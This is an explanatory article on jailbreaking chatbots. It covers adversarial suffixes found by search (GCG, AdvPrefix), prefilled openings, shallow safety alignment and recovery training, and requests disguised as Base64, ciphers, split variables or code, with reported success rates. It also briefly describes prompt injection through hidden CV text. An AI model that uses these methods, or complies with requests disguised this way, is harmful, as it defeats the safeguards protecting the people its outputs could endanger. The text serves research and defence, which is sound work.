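# Jailbreaking chatbots with code-disguised requests and machine-generated strings

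## How a chatbot comes to refuse, and what it means to override it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The best-known early examples were role-play scenarios that people wrote by hand and traded online after ChatGPT's release. Two other kinds need no role-play. In one, the attacker rewrites the request as program code, cipher text or structured data. In the other, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a string that a computer found by searching for text that makes an affirmative reply likely. The string is usually gibberish to a human reader. Both methods depend on how a language model produces text and on what developers change in the model when they teach it to refuse.

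### Tokens and the chat format

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, whose search method underlies most later work on machine-generated strings, write the probability of the next token as $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the tokens so far. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is then a product:

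$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Each token's probability depends on every token before it, so the first words of a reply strongly affect the rest. This is why many attackers aim for an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". The probability of a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is calculated the same way, and it is high after some inputs and low after others. The software can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks less likely tokens.

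The model still works this way when it becomes a chatbot. *Chat templates*, a programming guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever it receives, and train it further on text laid out as messages. When someone uses the chatbot, software joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens, special markers that show who is speaking. A system message with standing instructions usually comes first, then the user's message, then a marker that opens the assistant's reply. In one of the guide's examples, the system message asks for the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model continues from the end of the sequence with a reply in that style. If the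 software leaves out the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The user controls only the middle of the prompt, and the markers around it affect whether the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three open models the same harmful requests with and without the control tokens that follow the user's message. Without them, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, that of Qwen2-7B from 98.0% to 81.3%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 100% to 85.3%. Some of the drop may not be compliance, since Zhao and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a non-refusal, and a model that lacks the marker for its own turn can ramble. Even so, the refusals clearly depend on the format as well as the content of the request.

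### Where a refusal comes from

A base model has little tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to base models and to the chat versions developers made from them, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies 68.6% of the time, and its chat version never did. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

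Safety training accounts for most of that gap. It usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies written by people, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates its own replies, each reply gets a score based on human preferences, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Both parts adjust the same weights that produce all the model's other replies, until a refusal becomes the most likely continuation after the kinds of harmful request that the training covered. Neither part adds a list of forbidden topics or a routine that checks each request against a policy.

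The resulting refusals can be very uniform. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals from Qwen2.5 began with the same few words. This uniformity seems to be declining. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical, whereas newer models vary the wording and give reasons.

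Developers no longer train only for refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the models behind ChatGPT used to be trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which made them brittle when a prompt hid the user's intent. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained for the safety of the output instead. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a holiday show or an explosion. A model with the newer training can answer in general terms and withhold the dangerous detail. This makes jailbreaks harder to measure, because a reply can now fall between full compliance and refusal.

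Because refusal is a tendency learned in training, it can be inconsistent even without an attack. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plainly worded harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts were refused on some runs and partly or fully complied with on others. Most of this instability was in borderline material. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where replies should hardly vary, which Larsen attributes partly to inconsistency in the model that judged the replies. Given these limits and the small size of the models tested, the results don't show that a quarter of refusals are down to chance.

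The speed with which refusal can be trained away is stronger evidence that it is a tendency and not a fixed rule. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat version further on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. A jailbreak has to achieve something similar through the input alone, without changing the weights. It also has to act early. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* shows that, on all seven models tested, a simple linear readout of the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, almost perfectly separates prompts the model will refuse from prompts it will answer.

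### Two ways past a refusal

Suppose a chatbot has learned to refuse questions about pancakes. An attacker might disguise such a question as a short, unfinished program that lists the words "pancake" and "recipe", and ask the model to complete the function that returns the result. The attacker could also use a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. The prompt doesn't look like a question about pancakes, but a capable model can work out that it is one.

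An attacker who uses automated search types "Give me a pancake recipe" in plain English and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a computer has found by testing many replacements. Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), keeps the replacements that make a reply beginning "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" more likely. The suffix may contain punctuation, word fragments and scraps of code, and a person reading it could not tell what the request is or why the suffix works.

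Both attacks make a refusal less likely while keeping the request intelligible to the model, and an attacker needs both effects. The model cannot answer a request that is disguised too well, and a suffix that is too disruptive makes it answer something else. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely, but would be useless. They ran into a version of this problem when they joined three suffixes into one long one. GPT-4 then complied less often because it more often asked the user to clarify.

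### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why such inputs exist. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails and uses each to design new attacks, which is a reasonable way to test the explanation.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and be safe. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would go against the first two. In one attack that Wei and colleagues tested, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual vocabulary of a refusal. Following the rules makes the typical first words of a refusal unlikely, so the reply starts some other way, and continuing it is then far more natural than abruptly reversing. On 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, GPT-4 complied with 25%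 under this attack and 3% without it. When the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 complied with none, which rules out the idea that any long and fussy prompt would have worked.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns from a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had evidently learned to read Base64, but their safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests written in it. The models could therefore follow an encoded request that did not trigger their tendency to refuse. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. With the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded on only 3%, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the input. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem and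 could make it worse, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

The Base64 attack encoded both the question and the answer. When it encoded only the question, its success rate fell to 9% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude v1.3, so unfamiliar input was not enough by itself. Wei and colleagues suspect that a model that starts answering in plain text is more likely to switch to a refusal partway through. They say their confirmation is indirect, because nobody outside the companies could inspect how these models were trained.

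These figures are for models from the spring of 2023 and are now out of date, but the two explanations have held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still sorts failures this way, and tests whether combining techniques that a model resists individually can take a prompt beyond what its safety training covered. The 2023 results already pointed that way, since the best combination of simple attacks worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4, far more than any of those attacks did alone.

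Code and cipher disguises work mainly through mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives also contribute, since "complete this program" is an instruction the model would otherwise follow. The classification of adversarial suffixes is an inference, because Wei and colleagues published before GCG appeared. A suffix that makes the model likely to open with an affirmative phrase exploits its tendency to continue a reply once it has begun, which belongs under competing objectives. But strings of gibberish are also unlike anything a developer would think to put in safety training, so mismatched generalisation probably contributes too.

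### Who attacks whom, and with what access

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, give a compact formal definition. The attacker takes a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse and applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(\mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})),\,P_{\text{harm}}\big)=\text{true}$$

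The judge, a person or another model, compares the reply with the original request and never sees the disguised one. For the pancake program, the judge checks whether the reply gives a recipe, regardless of how tidy the code is.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to rate it highly. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and overrides the developer's policy. The same adversarial string could in principle be used in either attack.

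Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would alter the probability of a given reply. A black-box attacker sees only its replies. Disguising a request as code requires only black-box access, so anyone with a chat window can try it. GCG requires white-box access, so attackers run it on openly released models, but the strings it produces sometimes work on closed models too.

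### AdvBench and HarmBench

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the attacker's inputs, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply to $x_i$ at a length of $T$ tokens, $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits that behaviour and 0 if not. The number depends on who or what classifies the replies and on which requests are used.

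Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test GCG. They first described it as having 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. The behaviours are instructions, and any reasonable attempt by the model to carry one out counts as a success. Later papers use a version with 520 behaviours.

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because the results of earlier work were hard to compare. They counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups, and found that the length of the replies alone could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, across seven subject areas that include cybercrime, misinformation and chemical and biological weapons. Of the text behaviours, 200 resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted material,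 and 100 come with a passage of context, so that a search engine could not easily supply the answer. The researchers set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and the other 410 for testing.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench rely too much on overtly alarming words that real attackers would have no reason to use. Its experiments removed those words while keeping the malicious intent and every relevant detail. Used as a jailbreaking technique, this rewording reached success rates of 90% to 100%. The ten models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and others with a reputation for safety. The prompts contained no code, cipher or gibberish. If the result holds up, a good part of the safety that the two benchmarks measure is a response to vocabulary, and mismatched generalisation can occur with prompts much closer to ordinary English than the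 Base64 example suggests.

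## Why attackers aim for an affirmative first sentence

AdvBench's harmful strings give an attacker an exact text to aim for, but its harmful behaviours are requests that can have many acceptable answers. An attacker could pick one answer and search for a suffix that produces it, but Zou and colleagues saw two problems with that. The model may be unlikely to write that answer, and the suffix would work for only one request, when they wanted one that worked for many. So they targeted only the affirmative opening, hoping that a model that had begun to comply would continue.

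### Scoring an opening

A program that searches for a suffix needs a number by which to rank the candidates. That number is the loss. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the target opening of $H$ tokens, the loss is minus the logarithm of the opening's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

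Suppose the target has three tokens, and their probabilities after the plain request are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 0.009, so fewer than one in a hundred replies open with the target, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 4.71. If a suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the product becomes 0.513, so about half of the replies open with the target, and the loss falls to about 0.67. The first token, "Sure", contributed 3.91 of the original 4.71 because the later tokens were already fairly likely to follow it.

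Zou and colleagues use a target that repeats the request after "Sure". They note that earlier attacks on models that also accept images often needed only the first token, but in text, a target of "Sure" alone would reward a suffix that merely changed the subject. If the request is for a pancake recipe and a suffix leads the model to tell a joke instead, the model is unlikely to write "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", so the loss stays high and the search discards the suffix.

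### Asking for the opening, and forcing it

The simplest way to get an affirmative opening is to ask for one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues added an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" to 388 harmful requests. This succeeded on 5.7% of them with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without the instruction. It never worked on Claude 1, Claude 2 or PaLM-2, but it worked nearly every time on Pythia-12B, an openly released model. The instruction is still part of the request, so a model that refuses the request can ignore the instruction too.

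Someone who runs a model on their own computer can write the first words of its reply and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. This makes a good experiment because it separates the effect of an opening from the difficulty of getting the model to write it. Qi and colleagues had the chat version of Llama-2-7B continue from the first few tokens of harmful answers. The model had produced no harmful replies when asked directly, but the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty.

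Recent open-weight models still have this weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of forced opening on models whose weights anyone can download, using 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Averaged over six recent large models, a generic "Sure" succeeded 19.6% of the time, while an opening that named the request succeeded 47.1% of the time, which supports the decision to repeat the request in the target. The most effective kind of opening averaged 73.7%.

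When attackers could use every kind of opening, their success rate approached 100% on nearly all the models and reached 75% on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. This measure favors the attacker, because a request counts as a success if any one of 115 tries works. With the same number of tries and no forced opening, DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests, but most of the other large models refused far more consistently.

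### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute these results to what they call shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They first reversed the prefilling experiment by forcing base models to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal continues as a refusal, so training could make it look safe by making a refusing phrase likely at the start and changing little else.

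To see whether real chat models had taken this shortcut, the researchers paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then moved through each answer token by token, comparing the chat model's probabilities for the next token with the base model's. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate:

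$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_{v}p_{\text{chat}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training.

The best evidence that refusal depends more on a reply's first few tokens than on later ones comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues. Further training on 100 harmful examples ruins Llama-2's refusals. They repeated this training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values but only weakly constrained later ones. The rate of harmful replies rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

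Training gives a model little practice at refusing after a bad opening. Part of the reason is that people who write model replies for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad opening that could receive a low score.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training would favour the early tokens of a refusal. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal with some confidence, so there is little left to learn. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities, which determines how far a training step can move them, is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$,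 where $C$ is a constant bounding how sensitive the model's raw token scores are to its weights. For $\epsilon=0.01$ that is about $0.14C$. The measured probabilities were nearer 0.5, however, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $C$, which puts no useful limit on the gradient. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how strongly training would favour the early tokens.

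### Training a model to recover

If bad openings never appear in training, a developer can put them there. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2's chat version to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. For a chatbot that must not discuss pancakes, one example might read "Step 1: Whisk the eggs I cannot help with that." Training data normally lacks sentences like this because people don't write them. The researchers also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers so that it would stay useful.

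Retraining cut the success rate of five-token forced openings from 42.1% to 2.8%, and of forty-token openings from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a standard comparison with an older model, the share of the retrained model's answers that were preferred fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The success rate of GCG suffixes on AdvBench dropped from 65.6% to 19.0%, so they still worked much more often than forced openings did. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

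Lyu and colleagues tested the remedy on a case its training had not covered, a short harmful passage that appears partway through a refusal. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B's chat model, each given a different kind of extra training. The figures are success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Extra training | Passage at the start | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
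| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% and 84.3% | 76.6% and 85.8% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8% and 20.9% | 18.4% and 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% and 21.2% | 2.7% and 5.9% |

Recovery training clearly carries over to later positions, but not fully. Lyu and colleagues' alternative samples 32 random positions in a refusal, picks the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage, and trains the model to recover from there. This version also cut GCG's success rate on 200 HarmBench behaviours from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the comparison was with the original model, so it doesn't show that training on every position resists suffixes better than training on the start.

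Other researchers have tried to make safety hold deeper into the reply without using recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which a model meets its training material. This suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies more strongly than standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies did, with an average suppression score across three models of 9.0 instead of 3.3. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the control tokens that open the assistant's turn and inserts them again in the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at those tokens separates harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than its state at the surrounding words. A model can apparently continue a harmful reply even when its internal state marks the reply as harmful.

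### Models that reason before they answer

The evidence so far mostly suggests that reasoning models don't solve this problem, even though they write out their working before replying and so have room to notice a bad start. This working is often hidden from the user.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given a pair of prompts, one that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight final replies from that point. If $q$ is the share of replies that are refusals, $4q(1-q)$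 measures how open the outcome still is, from 0 when all the replies agree to 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

The reasoning often looked less settled than it was. Some traces swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about 74% of these swings came when the outcome was already practically fixed. Turning the reasoning on changed the usual verdict for at most 30% of prompts. With it on, three of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, the fourth refused more of both, and none became better at telling the two apart.

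If a model's early reasoning decides whether its answer is safe, an attacker can target that reasoning too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning and let them continue. One 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful prompts on its own, but to 35.1% when it started from the reasoning of a much less safe model. The less safe model's rate of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it started from the larger model's reasoning.

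Peng and colleagues turned this into a recovery training method called RECAP. During reinforcement learning, some harmful requests come with the beginning of unsafe reasoning, and some harmless ones come with reasoning that leans towards a needless refusal. The model earns a high reward only if its final answer is right despite the flawed beginning. On two models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, compared with the same reinforcement learning without the flawed beginnings. Helpfulness on harmless requests that models tend to refuse rose by 7.8%. The gain in helpfulness matters because Ri and colleagues found that existing defences mostly made reasoning models refuse more requests of all kinds, though RECAP was not among the methods they list. Peng and colleagues also chose two models that started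 with weak safety, so it is unclear whether RECAP would help a better-protected model as much.

A model can also be corrected while it is running. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), a separate model scores the reasoning as it is generated, and software inserts a short safety reminder if the score drops too low. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. On one benchmark, this lowered the attack success rate against one model from 63.3% to 5.7%.

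Released models show signs of progress. Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, resisted most openings forced into its reasoning. The attacker's success rate was 25% even when the attacker could try every opening, but it was at least 99% when the model answered without its reasoning stage. Other models sometimes wrote out the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final reply. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted this as a success for the attacker, because the attacker can read both.

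### When a yes leads nowhere

An affirmative first sentence often doesn't lead to an answer, although everything so far assumes that it does. A model might write "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and stop, or go on to a joke recipe that nobody could cook. Either reply would still produce the low loss that the search is designed to find.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is by running 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labelling the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, realistic and on topic, and by that standard roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 usually gave the affirmative opening followed by an empty or false answer. Lowering the loss reduced refusals, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80% because useless answers increased. Forcing the reply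 to begin with "Sure, here is", which amounts to a loss of zero, didn't help much either, so a better search algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

The standard opening can also be needlessly hard to obtain, because Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". Dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the loss and made attacks succeed more often.

AdvPrefix chooses an opening to suit each model and request. It takes candidates from models whose refusals someone has removed and scores them in two ways: how often the target model continues from the opening to a full answer, and how likely the opening is before any search begins. These pull in different directions, since a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is less probable, so the method uses a weighted combination. It can also accept any of several openings, with the loss

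$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sum_{y\in Y}p(y\mid\theta)$$

where $Y$ is the set of openings and $\theta$, in this formula, is the attack prompt. If two acceptable openings have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69, whereas aiming for the likelier one alone would give 1.20.

The results below are for 50 requests from AdvBench, with 40-token suffixes and a choice of several openings. An unfaithful reply accepts the request but is off topic, vague or unrealistic.

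| Model | Success, usual opening | Success, AdvPrefix | Unfaithful, usual opening | Unfaithful, AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.1% | 37.5% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.4% | 70.0% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5% | 61.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5% | 53.3% | 73.7% | 32.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from an easier setting where the search could write the whole prompt, not just a suffix. The same automatic judge helped select the openings and scored the attacks, which could have inflated the gains, but the attacks also improved when scored by three other judges. The researchers say none of the replies contained seriously harmful information that wasn't already on the internet.

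Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had already trained the newer models to avoid "Sure, here is" or to refuse after writing it. If so, the training covered the opening attackers commonly used, but a differently worded one still worked. They suggest adding openings like theirs to the training data.

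## Requests disguised as code or cipher text

An attacker needs only a chat window to disguise a request, whereas comparing target openings usually takes access to the model's weights to calculate how likely it is to write each one. The disguise might be Base64, a cipher, a few program variables or a whole unfinished program. Models differ a lot in what they can read, so the same disguise can fail on one model because it refuses and on another because it cannot read the request.

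### Base64 and letter ciphers

Base64 lets systems built for plain text carry any kind of data. It turns every three bytes into four characters from a set of 64. An English letter normally takes one byte, and "pancake" becomes "cGFuY2FrZQ==", with equals signs to fill out the last group. Anyone can reverse this with a standard program. A language model without such a program must have learned the correspondence from examples in its training text, and must apply it while predicting tokens.

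The Base64 attack that Wei and colleagues tested was much weaker, by about the same amount, when it encoded only the question or only the answer. The answer-only version worked on 6% of their 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude v1.3, so most of the effect came from encoding both.

Wei and colleagues had less success with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "pancake" into "cnapnxr". GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 32 prompts and refused seven. The other 20 outcomes were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the text. Five of the 12 clear outcomes (42%) were harmful, compared with 34% for Base64, but 12 cases are far too few to show that ROT13 weakens refusal more. With Claude v1.3, 91% of the outcomes were unclear. Wei and colleagues expected the protection from not understanding ROT13 to be temporary, and suggested that GPT-5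 might be able to follow instructions written in it.

Milder disguises were easier to read but also easier to refuse. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols, succeeded on 9% of the prompts with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Removing the vowels succeeded on 16% with GPT-4 and 6% with Claude. The researchers also had the models devise their own disguises. Claude came up with Base64 and GPT-4 with leetspeak in Spanish, and this approach succeeded on 22% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 12% with Claude.

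A simple formula helps in reading these numbers and the later ones. If $u$ is the chance that the model recovers the request from the disguise, and $r$ is the chance that it refuses once it has, then roughly

$$\text{success rate}\approx u\,(1-r)$$

A heavier disguise tends to lower both $u$ and $r$. In an invented example, a light disguise with $u=0.95$ and $r=0.9$ succeeds about 10% of the time, a moderate one with $u=0.8$ and $r=0.4$ succeeds 48% of the time, and a heavy one with $u=0.2$ and $r=0.1$ succeeds 18% of the time. The best disguise for the attacker is between the extremes, and it gets heavier as models get better at reading. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a model is safe or only that it couldn't read the disguised requests.

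### Pieces of a request in program variables

A few months before the Base64 experiments, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted a malware technique to prompts in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. Malware authors sometimes split a malicious program into pieces, none of which sets off a detector, and have the target computer reassemble them. A prompt can split a sentence in the same way. In one of the paper's harmless examples, one variable holds "Write a Twitter thread", another holds "on inflation", and the prompt tells ChatGPT to join the two and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote the thread.

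To follow a request split across variables, the model only has to remember what each variable contains, join the pieces in the right order and treat the result as an instruction. Kang and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could also handle a condition, such as joining one pair of strings if a certain word appears and another pair if it doesn't. They concluded that models that follow instructions well behave somewhat like computers running programs, and that attacks on computers would carry over to these models.

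Most of the obstacles were outside the model. OpenAI ran one content filter on the user's prompt and another on the reply, and the model itself could also refuse or give a useless answer. An attack counted as successful only if it got past all of these. The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. Without any disguise, every scam and product scenario got through, as did three of the five phishing ones. Splitting got 11 (92%) of the 12 scenarios that OpenAI's defences had stopped through.

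The variables can't be credited with all of that, because the prompts also used an element of role play, describing a fictional model with no filters and asking what it would reply. Deliberately misspelling sensitive words did even better and got every scenario through. In one example, the filters caught the prompt when it used either misspelling or splitting alone, but missed it when it used both.

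They also argue that filters are limited in principle. No general procedure can predict what every possible program will do without running it, so a filter that only reads the prompt may be unable to tell what a program-like prompt will lead to. That is true of programs in general, but a filter could easily join two strings and check the result. In practice, filtering is difficult because there are endless ways to split a sentence. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked.

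Wei and colleagues automated the idea by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases to split. This succeeded on 34% of their prompts with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude v1.3, the highest rate of any single technique on Claude v1.3. It did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they attributed to the model's difficulty with complicated inputs.

### Ciphers, invented encodings and configuration files

A Base64 prompt relies on what the model already knows. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a method that gives the model some help. A system message describes the role the model should play, a few enciphered examples show it how the conversation works, and the user's request follows in the same cipher, such as Morse code. The model has to decode the request, and the attacker can then decode the reply. The paper's title refers to the worry that capability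 itself creates this weakness, because only a capable model can hold a conversation in cipher.

The method has since given very uneven results. In tests on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 27%, ranging from 0.5% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini to 68% on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Weak safety training is a likelier explanation for Mistral-7B's result than high capability, because the model has only 7 billion parameters and also had the highest average success rate across all 13 attacks they tried.

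CodeChameleon, from 2024, works even if the model doesn't know the cipher. The attacker makes up an encoding and includes a function that reverses it, so the model only has to follow the function. This keeps $u$ high for any model that is good at code. It is also harder to defend against, because developers can train a model to refuse requests in Base64 or Morse code but can't list every encoding that someone might invent.

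In a variant from 2025, the attacker leaves the request in plain words but writes it in the style of a configuration or policy file, the kind of structured text that controls how software behaves. If this works, the effect must come from the format, perhaps because the model treats the text as settings to apply rather than a request to judge. Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence in 2023 that format alone could matter. When they asked for answers in JSON, a common format for structured data, they succeeded on 34% of their prompts with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude v1.3.

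### How CodeAttack works

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on code disguises, because it varies the disguise while keeping the request the same. The attack gives the model an unfinished three-part program and asks it to complete the code.

In the first, input encoding, the attacker stores the request in an ordinary data structure. For a harmless request, the simplest version is a string, and the next is a list of separate words:

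```
request = "Give me a pancake recipe"

request = ["Give", "me", "a", "pancake", "recipe"]
```

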